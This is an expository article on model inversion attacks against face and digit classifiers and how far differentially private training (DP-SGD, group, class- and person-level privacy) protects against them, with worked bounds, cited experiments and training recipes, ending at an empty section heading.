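# Does differential privacy stop model inversion? Attack accuracy at different privacy budgets and the cost in model accuracy

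## Model inversion and differentially private training

In a model inversion attack, the attacker picks one of the labels that a trained machine-learning model can assign and uses the model to infer what the training data for that label look like. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the result of a computation. Developers can train a neural network under such a limit, though this usually makes the network less accurate. People have proposed this training as a defence since the first inversion attacks, and researchers have disagreed for just as long about whether it works.

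Face classifiers are the usual test case. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) trained networks to identify the person in a photograph, using 30,000 pictures of 1,000 people from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits. Each network gives an image 1,000 scores, one per person, and picks the person with the highest score. The network under attack is called the target model, and the photographs it was trained on are the private data.

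Suppose one of the 1,000 people is called Anna, and an attacker who has the target model but none of its training photographs wants a picture of her. The basic method is to start from some image and repeatedly change it to raise the model's score for Anna. If the search succeeds, it ends at a face that people who know Anna would recognise. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used this method to recover recognisable faces from small networks, given only a name and access to the model. To invert deeper networks, later attackers limited the search to images that a generator trained on freely available photographs can produce.

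The recovered picture need not match any photograph in the private data. Inversion usually produces a representative example of the label, something like a composite of the features the model uses to distinguish Anna from the other 999. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) argue in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* that a person loses privacy when an attacker recovers an image of them, whether or not that image was in the training set.

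### What the attacker can see

How hard the search is depends on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A single gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises Anna's score. Anyone who can download the model, or copy it off a phone that runs it, has white-box access.

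With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs. Many services return confidence scores along with the predicted name, and Fredrikson and colleagues exploited these scores. The scores show whether a change to the image helped, but finding a good change this way takes many queries. The face images in that study had about 10,300 pixels, so estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel at a time takes more than 10,000 queries.

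Label-only access is the narrowest case. The service returns only a name, so the attacker learns whether the model labels an image as Anna, but not whether a change to the image has brought it closer to that label. Inversion is still feasible, although Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart remarked in 2015 that it would seem impossible under these conditions. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) includes attacks that use labels alone. One method is to probe for the boundary where the model's answer changes.

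### Neighbouring attacks

Authors mix up the names of model inversion and several related attacks. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training set. For example, an attacker who already has a photograph of Anna tests whether the model was trained on it. Attribute inference uses a model to fill in one unknown attribute of a person whose other attributes the attacker knows. Gradient inversion reconstructs training inputs from the gradients that several parties exchange while they train a model together. The attacker has to see those gradients, whereas model inversion needs only the finished model.

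Part of the confusion goes back to the origin of the term. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced "model inversion" for an attack on a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. Their attacker knows the patient's actual dose and some of the other details. The attacker runs each possible variant of a gene through the model and keeps the one that best explains the dose, allowing for how common each variant is. One of the two genes had only three variants. This is attribute inference in the vocabulary above, and guessing among three values recovers much less information than reconstructing a face. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023), in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, warn that usage is still inconsistent,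 so readers have to check which kind of experiment supports a claim that a defence "stops model inversion".

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy comes from the statistical analysis of confidential databases. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, describes it as a promise that the holder of the data makes to each person in them: allowing the use of your data in a study will not affect you, for better or worse. The formal version compares two runs of the same randomised procedure, on datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. For a face classifier, D might be D′ with one labelled photograph of Anna added. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

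Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is an entire training run, and its outcome is the trained model with all its parameters. S can be any set of models, such as all those that give a certain photograph of Anna a score above 0.9. Because D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality limits the change in both directions. So whatever property an attacker checks the finished model for, the chance of finding it is nearly the same with or without Anna's photograph in the training set.

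How near "nearly" is depends on the privacy budget, ε. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The table below assumes δ is zero. For an outcome that would occur in 1 training run in 100 without Anna's photograph, the third column gives the most often it could occur with the photograph included. The last column expresses the same limit as the most certain someone could become that the photograph was in the training set, if they started at even odds and then examined the model as closely as they liked.

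| ε | e^ε | 1-in-100 outcome, at most | 50% suspicion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1 in 100 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7 in 100 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | no limit | 99.995% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee still allows an attacker to reach near-certainty. An actual attacker may fall far short of that, because ε bounds the worst outcome for the worst pair of datasets. Demelius and colleagues describe a considerable gap in many studies between this bound and what attacks achieved. Many practitioners took the gap as a reason to train with a high ε, but it could also have meant that the attacks were weak.

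The companion parameter δ is a small probability with which the bound set by ε may fail. Practitioners usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. A value well below that is safer, because a procedure that published one of 30,000 photographs at random would satisfy the definition with ε close to zero and δ = 1/30,000, yet would not protect the person whose photograph it published. A δ of 0.00001 is a common choice for datasets of this size.

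No later computation on the model can weaken the differential privacy bound, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The bound also holds whatever else the attacker knows, including information from other databases or newspapers.

### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks ordinarily learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the training program draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the error on them with respect to the model's parameters, and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that reduces the error. One odd photograph can pull hard on the average, and nothing limits the pull. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, changed the step so that a limit exists. Their method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, is now the most popular way to train a private network. With N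 training examples, one step goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch. Each example enters it independently with the same probability q, so the expected batch size is L = qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example i in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If the length of gᵢ exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone. In symbols, replace gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
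4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by L. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Move the parameters against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate η sets.

Written as one line, with θ for the parameters and clip(gᵢ) for the result of step 3:

θ ← θ − (η/L) · [ Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC ].

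With 30,000 photographs, q = 0.01, C = 1 and σ = 4, a batch holds about 300 photographs. Each photograph, however unusual, adds a vector of length at most 1 to the sum. The noise along that vector's direction has a standard deviation of 4, which is enough to hide the contribution. If all 300 photographs push in the same direction, their contributions can add up to 300, and the noise barely changes the total. DP-SGD therefore preserves what many examples have in common and hides most of what is peculiar to one of them.

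Each step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so the (ε, δ) of a finished model has to cover all the steps together. Privacy accounting computes this total. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues starts from the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the same outcome under D and under D′. This loss varies with the random noise. For each step, the accountant bounds the moments of the loss, which measure how often and how far it is from zero. It then adds up the bounds for all the steps and converts the sum into an ε for the chosen δ. Random batches lower ε because Anna's photograph is not in the batch in most steps. For a run of T steps, ε is roughly proportional to q√T/σ.

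With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps (100 passes over the data), the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while an older composition theorem gives 9.34 for the same run. The values differ only because the proof improved, so two papers may report different ε values for equally private models. The analysis assumes that every example enters every batch independently, but in practice, as Abadi and colleagues acknowledge, programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches because that is faster.

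### Why people expected protection, and why others doubted it

DP-SGD limits what a network can learn from any one photograph, but model inversion reconstructs what a label looks like, which the network can learn from many photographs together. DP-SGD seemed a natural defence because a reconstructed face resembles a memorised photograph, and its limit holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows how the training worked and controls the rest of the training data. Abadi and colleagues cited the face reconstructions of 2015 as an example of what a determined adversary can extract, and a recent survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), still calls DP-SGD the dominant training-time defence against inversion. In the paper that gave inversion its name, Fredrikson and colleagues called differential privacy an "oft-proposed solution" and observed that it guards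 against finding out whether a patient was in the training set, but does not explicitly aim to protect the patient's attributes. Similarly, a classifier that recognises Anna must have learned something about her appearance, and from thirty photographs of her it can learn nearly the same thing if any one of them is missing.

Differential privacy deliberately does not prevent harms that come from general findings. In a parable from Dwork's 2011 paper, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up, as they would have if she had not taken part. A definition that ruled out this harm would rule out learning anything from data. Experts on differential privacy took the same position in the title of a 2021 reply to a study of the US census, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) applies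 similar reasoning to inversion: the features that an attacker recovers describe a whole class, and they describe the training data in particular only when the training sample makes up the entire class.

This reasoning is harder to accept for a face classifier. The finding that smoking causes cancer is about smokers in general, but the class labelled "Anna" contains only one person, and what the model has learned about that class is her face. Someone can accept Dwork's argument about Mary and still think that a model that reveals Anna's face fails to protect her privacy.

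The disagreement continued into 2026. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* appeared in March, and in June *Beyond Homophily*, a paper on reconstructing private graphs, took the opposite view, that differential privacy protects against membership inference but "only marginally impedes inversion". It cites three papers in support, the latest from 2020. One of them, the paper that introduced DP-SGD, contains no inversion experiments.

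A defence can work for reasons outside its guarantee, so the scope of differential privacy's guarantee cannot settle whether it stops model inversion. The noise in DP-SGD might blur Anna's face along with her individual photographs. It also makes the model less accurate, and a model that has trouble recognising Anna may be hard to invert for that reason alone. The first question is whether DP-SGD makes inversion attacks fail more often at privacy budgets that leave the target model accurate enough to use. If it does, the second is whether they fail more often than they would against a model trained without differential privacy to the same, lower accuracy.

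## What the guarantee covers: a record, a person or a class

The definition of differential privacy leaves open what counts as one record. So far a record has been a single labelled photograph, but an inversion attacker tries to recover what thirty photographs of Anna have in common. The weaker guarantee for all thirty can be calculated from the guarantee for one.

### Group privacy

Let D be a training set with 30 photographs of Anna, and let D′ be the same set without them. Taking the photographs out one at a time gives a chain of datasets from D to D′, each differing from the next by one record. Each link can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k links can raise it by at most e^(kε). Each link also adds δ, which the other links multiply. The total is

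Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Under this property, called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. At ε = 1 and k = 30, the factor is e^30, about 10.7 trillion. If an outcome would occur in 1 training run in 100 without Anna's photographs, the upper bound on its probability with them is about 107 billion, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. With the usual δ of 0.00001, the guarantee fails sooner, because the δ term also grows with k and on its own exceeds 1 at the thirteenth photograph.

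The guarantee is weaker for MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits with about 6,000 images of each. A record-level ε of 0.1, which practitioners regard as strict, becomes 600 for all the images of one digit, and e^600 has 261 digits. A guarantee of ε = 1 for a whole class would need a record-level ε of about 0.033 for Anna's photographs and about 0.00017 for the images of a digit.

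The formula might be crude, but it can be checked against an exact calculation for the simplest form of DP-SGD, where every photograph enters every batch. If one photograph's gradient is as large as clipping allows at every step, a guarantee of (1, 0.00001) lets it shift the outcome of the run by about 0.27 standard deviations of the noise. Thirty such photographs whose gradients all point the same way shift it by about 8. A tester who starts at even odds and sees every noisy update would then be right 99.997% of the time about whether Anna's photographs were used. Photographs of one person under one label plausibly do have gradients that point in similar directions.

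Small groups keep some protection. If Anna appears in three photographs and ε is 0.5 for each, her guarantee is ε = 1.5. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) says that differential privacy protects information held by a few people, but not a "secret" embedded in the data of many. *GAMIN* (2019), a paper on a black-box inversion attack, concludes that defending a classifier would need some form of group privacy over all the items in a class. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang and colleagues suspect that record-level privacy could even help the attacker, since a network that cannot learn the peculiarities of single images may learn the generic features of a class better.

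One well-known argument treats an empty bound of this kind as proof that the defence fails.

### The two games of Wang, Zhang and Jia

Wang and colleagues tried to prove that differential privacy cannot stop model inversion in any useful model. They describe the attack as a game in which a server draws n training records from a population and trains a classifier on them. The server then draws one more record from the same population and gives the attacker the classifier, the new record's label and any part of the record that is not sensitive. The attacker wins by guessing a chosen property of the sensitive part, such as the hair colour of the person in the picture. Because the extra record need not come from the training set, the game also counts successful attacks on photographs that were not used to train the model.

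An attacker can sometimes win by luck or general knowledge. To subtract those wins, the proof uses a second classifier, trained on real faces and names paired at random. The attacker's advantage is its win rate against the original classifier minus its win rate against the second.

The scrambled data also serve in a distinguishing game. The server tosses a coin, trains on genuine or scrambled data accordingly, and hands over the classifier. The attacker has to say which data the server used. Blind guessing wins half the time. If G is the best win rate that any attacker can reach in the distinguishing game, Wang and colleagues' first theorem is

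advantage ≤ 2G − 1.

The proof uses an inversion attack to build a distinguisher, which guesses whether a model is genuine or scrambled. The distinguisher draws a fresh record, runs the attack on it, and answers "genuine" if the attack succeeds and "scrambled" if it fails. If the attack succeeds 70% of the time against a genuine model and 10% of the time against a scrambled one, the distinguisher is right on 70% of genuine models and 90% of scrambled ones. That averages to 80%, which is 50% plus half of the attack's 60-point advantage. So if no distinguisher can be right much more than half the time, no inversion attack can succeed much more often against a genuine model than against a scrambled one.

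The second theorem brings in differential privacy. A genuine and a scrambled training set almost surely differ in all n records, so group privacy applies with k = n. With δ = 0, it makes the chance of a right answer in the distinguishing game at most e^(nε) times the chance of a wrong one, or G ≤ e^(nε) · (1 − G). Solving for G gives

G ≤ e^(nε)/(e^(nε) + 1).

The limit on G here depends only on the product nε. If ε is exactly 1/n, the limit is 73.1% however large the dataset grows. For the limit to approach one half, ε must shrink faster than 1/n. For 30,000 photographs, holding the advantage below 10 percentage points takes an ε of about 0.0000067. Even then, the usual δ of 0.00001 would raise the limit on the advantage above 10 points, since it adds about 0.15 to the limit on G.

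No training algorithm can learn anything under such a budget. Wang and colleagues conclude that, because the bound is tight, differential privacy cannot mitigate inversion while keeping the model reasonably useful.

That conclusion does not follow. A bound is tight if some private algorithm reaches it, and this one depends only on ε, δ and n. An algorithm that publishes a slightly noisy count of the photographs whose face and name match comes close to the bound, because scrambling changes the count by tens of thousands. Another algorithm ignores the data and publishes the same model every time. It satisfies differential privacy for every ε and reveals nothing about Anna, yet at ε = 1 the formula still gives a limit of practically 100%. DP-SGD lies somewhere between these two, and the theorem does not show where.

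The distinguishing game is also much easier to win than the inversion game. Anyone with a few labelled photographs can test the classifier on them. If it labels 80% correctly, the training data were genuine, and if it labels one in a thousand correctly, they were scrambled. G is therefore close to 1 for every accurate classifier, with or without differential privacy, and the first theorem then allows an advantage close to 1. The same reasoning would count against any defence that leaves a model useful, including the one Wang and colleagues propose, which penalises the mutual information between a model's input and its output. The theorems establish that record-level privacy gives no guarantee about a class, but not that inverting a DP-SGD model succeeds.

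### A strong bound for a single record

The guarantee protects against an attacker who wants one particular photograph much better than you would expect from its ε. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the finished model's parameters and every training record except one, and tries to reconstruct the missing record. The paper defines a training algorithm as (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no such attack comes within an error of η of the missing record with probability greater than γ.

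The bound starts from a baseline κ, the best success rate of someone who has the same background knowledge about the record, has never seen the model and must settle on a single guess. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then

γ = κ · e^ε.

If the attacker receives a model trained without the missing record, the model has no information about that record, so the attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting the record back in the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a successful attack, by at most e^ε, so the attack then succeeds with probability at most e^ε κ.

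Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the example of a photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. The attacker wants only the plate number. There are 10,000 possible plates, so κ = 0.0001 if all are equally likely. At ε = 5 the factor e^5 is 148.4, so the attacker finds the right plate with probability at most 1.48%. At the same ε, someone trying only to find out whether the photograph was in the training set, starting from even odds, could be 99.3% certain. The table applies the formula to three secrets with equally likely values.

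| Possible values | Blind guess | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 | Limit at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a gene variant) | 33.3% | 90.6% | no limit | no limit |
| 10,000 (a number plate) | 0.01% | 0.027% | 1.48% | no limit |
| 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.000027% | 0.0015% | 0.22% |

The harder a secret is to guess, the larger the ε that still protects it. For records with d dimensions, Balle and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, any ε that grows more slowly than d is enough to prevent reconstruction. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues are consistent with this. When they gave an attacker all the noisy gradients of a DP-SGD run but no list of candidates, reconstruction began to work only between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles.

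Hayes and colleagues also derived a sharper bound for DP-SGD itself. They reduced the worst possible target record to a simple signal: at each step, the record adds 1 to a noisy number if it is in the batch, and 0 if it is not. When every record enters every batch, the bound has a closed form,

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. For a run of this kind with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, √T/σ is about 1.12, and the limit for the number plate falls from 1.48% to 0.47%. With random batches there is no such formula, and Hayes and colleagues estimate the bound by simulation.

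They then found that two training runs with the same ε can carry different risks. They fixed ε = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 100 steps, gave the attacker ten candidate records to choose from, and varied the probability q that a record enters a batch, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4. Blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time. At q = 0.01, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate was about 20%, and their best attack reached about 15%. At q = 0.99, the bound was about 35% and the attack reached about 32%.

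The two runs differ because a pair (ε, δ) describes an algorithm very roughly. A full description is a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate in a membership test. Many curves satisfy the same (ε, δ), and the reconstruction bound depends on the curve's height at κ. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) write this bound as γ ≤ 1 − f(κ), where f is the curve, and show in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the same expression covers attribute inference and the singling out of individuals.

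One example is the state-level data of the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. A standard analysis based on ε allows an attribute-inference attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over a blind guess, while an analysis based on the full privacy curve allows at most 52. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the curve allows a gain of less than 0.001. Anyone who reports a privacy budget should therefore also report q, σ and T, so that others can compute the curve.

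These theorems do not protect Anna's face, because they assume an attacker who already has every other training record, including 29 labelled photographs of her. Someone with those photographs can produce a recognisable picture of her without any model, so κ is close to 1 and the bound κ · e^ε sets no useful limit. In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) prove a version for a more realistic attacker, who has none of the training records and knows only the distribution they come from. But that distribution includes what people labelled "Anna" look like, which is all an inversion attacker wants to learn. Balle and colleagues note that inversion may reveal training data only in aggregate, and that the aggregate is sensitive when each label is a person.

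### Making the class or the person the unit

The obvious fix is to change what counts as a record. *Broadening Differential Privacy for Deep Learning Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposes doing this for classes, and lead author Qiuchen Zhang's dissertation, *Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2021), describes the method in full. Class-level differential privacy uses the same inequality, but D and D′ now differ in all the records of one class. For example, pictures of the letter *a* in D′ might replace every picture of the digit 0.

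At each step, the training algorithm picks each class, rather than each image, with probability q. It averages the gradients of all the images in a chosen class, clips that average to a fixed maximum length, sums the clipped averages and adds noise. A class of 6,000 images and a class of 20 each contribute one vector of at most that length, so ε does not grow with class size. Zhang proves that ε is at most about 4q√(T · ln(1/δ))/σ. This bound has the same form as the one for ordinary DP-SGD, except that q is now the share of classes picked at each step.

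Protecting a person or a class leaves fewer units to add up than protecting a record, so the same noise hides more of the signal. The example run in the previous section added up vectors from about 300 photographs against noise of 4. A collection with 153 people and q = 0.33 gives about 50 vectors per step, and with the ten classes of MNIST, class-level noise would swamp the signal. For that case Zhang defines subclass-level differential privacy, in which D and D′ differ in one predefined part of a class. A clustering algorithm split each digit into 50 groups of about 120 similar-looking images.

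Zhang trained record-level and subclass-level models to the same test accuracy, so that accuracy could not explain any difference in robustness. The same network trained without differential privacy reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST.

| Test accuracy on MNIST | ε per image (δ = 0.00001) | ε per subclass (δ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 6 | 18.6 |
| 93% | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 91% | 0.5 | 7 |

The attack was a white-box search over pixels, with added penalties that favour clean images. The score was the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest training image of the class, where a larger distance means a safer model. The attack produced recognisable digits from the record-level models, even at ε = 0.5, but not from the subclass-level models. The subclass-level models had larger distances for every digit at every accuracy. Their distances also grew as ε fell, while those of the record-level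 models showed no clear relation to ε.

The second test used Faces94, which contains portraits of 153 people, and a very simple classifier that reached 100% accuracy without differential privacy. Record-level training gave 99.5%, 99.2% and 99% accuracy at ε = 9.1, 4.2 and 2.7. Class-level training gave the same accuracies at ε = 62, 45.5 and 40.5, and the attack again did worse against the class-level models.

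Class-level noise reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on faces, and subclass-level noise reduced it by 3 to 8 points on digits. The face figure is probably too favourable. Each person had only 20 original photographs, which Zhang expanded to 220 by automatic alteration before splitting them at random into training and test images. Altered copies of the same photograph could therefore appear in both sets.

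The guarantees provide almost no formal protection. At ε = 40.5 an outcome may become e^40.5 times more likely, and the δ of 0.01 is larger than 1/153, so an algorithm that published one random person's photographs would satisfy the guarantee. Zhang writes that the absolute values of ε are not very meaningful here and that the comparison at equal accuracy matters. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it means that the noise stopped this attack without the theorem guaranteeing that it would. The attack was also weak by later standards, since it searched over raw pixels and used no public photographs.

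No algorithm can give class-level privacy at a small ε and still recognise faces reliably. Suppose a classifier of 1,000 people is trained with Anna's photographs replaced by a stranger's. It has no evidence linking Anna's face to her name. Averaged over people drawn from the same population, such a model picks the right name one time in 1,000. Under class-level privacy, a model trained on the real photographs can be right at most e^ε times as often, plus δ. That is about 0.27% of the time at ε = 1, and 80% accuracy requires an ε of at least 6.7. The same bound applies to inversion. If a blind guess at a face would pass for Anna one time in 1,000, a guarantee loose enough for 80% recognition also allows an attacker to succeed up to about 80% of the time.

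Person-level privacy lets D and D′ differ in all the records of one person. The mechanism is like Zhang's, but with people in place of classes. It picks people at random, combines each person's gradients, clips once per person and adds noise. Zhang notes that earlier work had used this unit to train language models, under the name user-level privacy, and to train across many clients. In a face classifier with one label per person, person-level and class-level privacy mostly coincide, although only person-level privacy covers a photograph labelled with a friend's name in which Anna stands in the background. The two differ more for a digit classifier, where person-level privacy would protect each writer's handwriting but leave the general shape of a 7 exposed.

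Developers can also pick the wrong unit without noticing. Cummings and colleagues examine data on about 166,000 births in 2014 that Israel's Ministry of Health published with a total ε of 9.98. The most obvious unit is one birth, but a mother who had two single births that year has two records, so her ε doubles to 19.96 under group privacy.

### Whether population-level inference is a breach

The objection from Dwork's parable remains: learning what a class looks like may not violate anyone's privacy.

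*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) is an early demonstration that supports calling this kind of inference a breach. Cormode took census-like data on 30,718 adults and published only noisy counts, such as how many people with a given level of education have a given occupation. From those counts, Cormode built a simple classifier that predicts a person's occupation from their other attributes. Always guessing the most common of the 14 occupations would be right 13% of the time. The classifier did clearly better than that at the privacy budgets then in use, ε between 0.1 and 1, and still beat guessing at ε = 0.01. It was about as accurate for people whose data was not in the counts.

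As Cormode says, this does not violate differential privacy. But an attacker who has become confident of someone's secret does not care whether that person took part in the study. The attacker would not spend millions on a genetic study to learn one neighbour's risk of disease, but can use published statistics to make the same prediction for free. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) makes the related point that an accurate inference of one record from the others can put a person at risk.

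Ten experts argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that predicting a person's race from surname and address does not breach their privacy. They were answering a working paper that found such predictions were as accurate with the private census data as with the older release, for about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The experts considered this a success because the data had kept their statistical value. They argue that the prediction is based on a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and that it changes if the voter moves across the country or takes another surname. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) turns this idea into a criterion, under which an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including that person's own data caused it.

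Both tests show that inverting a face classifier breaches a person's privacy by the experts' own standard, although the record-level guarantee suggests otherwise. The picture that an attacker recovers for the label "Anna" does not change when Anna moves house. If the developer removes all of her photographs, the attacker can no longer recover her face, so her data caused the inference. Removing only one photograph would not show this. The record-level guarantee does not rule out the breach because its unit is a single photograph rather than all of a person's photographs.

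Wang and colleagues report that inversion attacks succeeded about equally well on training and test data, and they take this to mean that the threat extends to the whole population. But in the face experiments, the test data are other photographs of the same people, so the result shows that the model has learned a person's face, not just one picture of it. Even for faces, the generative attack's reconstructions were closer to the training images than to the test images, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting or to the strength of a white-box attack.

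The warfarin model was tested on patients who were not in its training data, and here Cormode and the ten experts do disagree. A patient who never joined the study can still have a gene variant inferred from the model and the prescribed dose. Cormode would call this inference a disclosure, while the ten experts would call it science. No guarantee about inclusion can help, whether it protects records or people, because the training data contain nothing about this patient. The only remedies are to restrict who may use the model or to build one that captures less of the link between genes and dose, which is the link the study set out to find.

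A developer who agrees with Cormode can choose other privacy definitions. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) points to Pufferfish, a framework in which the developer names the secrets to protect and the beliefs an attacker may hold, and to attribute privacy, which applies Pufferfish to properties of a whole dataset, such as the proportion of people with some trait. The developer could name "what Anna looks like" as the secret, but a classifier that has to recognise Anna would face much the same ceiling as under class-level privacy. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) suggests that policymakers worried about attacks outside the guarantee combine differential privacy with other privacy technologies or with rules on data use.

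## Training the private models and measuring the lost accuracy

To test whether DP-SGD stops inversion, researchers first train a series of target models on the same photographs, with the same network and code but different privacy budgets. Careless training makes the private models lose more accuracy than the guarantee requires, and an attack may then fail only because the models learned little about anyone.

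### The series of models

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, ask researchers to report accuracy at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, because it is unclear whether 90% at ε = 1 is better than 95% at ε = 2. Those four budgets also suit an inversion test, with ε = 0.1 added as a stricter setting and ε = 10 as a looser one. At ε = 0.1, a face classifier will probably do little better than guessing. If no model up to ε = 10 is accurate enough to deploy, the tester should try larger budgets until one is, and state that its privacy guarantee is weak.

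The series also needs two models with no privacy guarantee. The first is the ordinary model, which provides the baseline accuracy and the attack success that the defence has to reduce. It should have the same architecture as the private models, including any changes made for private training. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) also draws the batches for its non-private model in the same random way as for its private ones.

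The other model has clipping but no noise, so its ε is infinite and it has no differential privacy guarantee. Clipping changes what a network learns by reducing the influence of photographs with large gradients. *DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve private training algorithms and found that clipping provides much of the defence against membership inference. If inversion fails against the clipped model as often as against the noisy models, neither the noise nor the guarantee stopped the attack.

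The noise is random, so two runs with identical settings give different models. Mokhtari and colleagues trained each model three times and reported the spread.

### Settings for each private model

The choice of privacy unit comes first because it determines whether the program clips once per photograph or once per person. The difference matters even for people with few images. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that Mokhtari and colleagues recommend, has 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each, so a record-level ε of 1 corresponds to a patient-level ε of about 3.5 for the average patient.

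Mokhtari and colleagues set δ to the largest power of ten no greater than one divided by the number of training records, which is 0.00001 for 30,000 photographs.

The noise grows in proportion to the clipping limit C, so lowering C reduces the noise, but it also clips more gradients and distorts their average. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, divide the clipped gradients by C, so that changing the limit no longer changes the size of each training step, and fix C at 1. Earlier researchers had found that a wide range of limits works nearly equally well if they are small enough and the learning rate is set to match.

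**Batch size, noise and number of steps.** De and colleagues fix ε, δ and the batch size, try several noise multipliers, and use the accountant to compute how many steps each one allows, with less noise allowing fewer. They tune the noise multiplier and the learning rate separately for each ε. Large batches helped throughout their experiments, up to the largest they tried, 16,384 images. Few graphics cards can hold that many gradients, but Abadi and colleagues had already described how to compute the gradients in small groups and add the noise once for the whole batch.

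**Normalisation.** Most image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals from each image using the average and spread of the whole batch. This breaks the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD because one person's photograph changes the gradients of every other image in the batch, so clipping that photograph's own gradient no longer limits its influence. Group normalisation avoids this by rescaling within each image. If the network is pretrained on public data, group normalisation has to replace batch normalisation before pretraining.

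De and colleagues measured how much each part of their recipe adds to accuracy. They trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, starting without normalisation and adding one change at a time.

| Change | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting point, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Rescaling the weights of each convolution | 71.2% |
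| 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.7% |

The altered copies are crops and mirror images. The program averages the gradients of each photograph's 16 copies before clipping, so each photograph still adds one vector of length at most C and ε stays the same. Averaging the parameters across steps does not change ε either, because ε is already calculated for an attacker who sees the model after every step.

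The recipe does not work equally well on other data. When Mokhtari and colleagues repeated these steps on medical images at ε = 3, extra copies generally helped on chest X-rays but not on EyePACS, a collection of retina photographs. Wei and colleagues found that group normalisation and a smoother activation function (tanh) each reduce the accuracy loss, but harm accuracy when combined. A tester therefore has to tune on the data at hand, and each tuning run on private data adds to the total ε. De and colleagues did not include tuning in their ε. This does not matter for an experiment on public photographs, but if a company trains a hundred models on its customers' faces and keeps the best, its total ε is higher than that of the winning run.

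ε depends on the accountant as well as the training run, so a report should name the accountant. It should also say how it defines neighbouring datasets. The definition used so far adds or removes one record, but some papers replace one record with another. Wei and colleagues point out that a guarantee of ε under the first definition becomes 2ε under the second. De and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks on their own models to check the code. This is sensible because one misplaced operation can void the guarantee without visibly affecting training.

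### Why face classifiers lose so much

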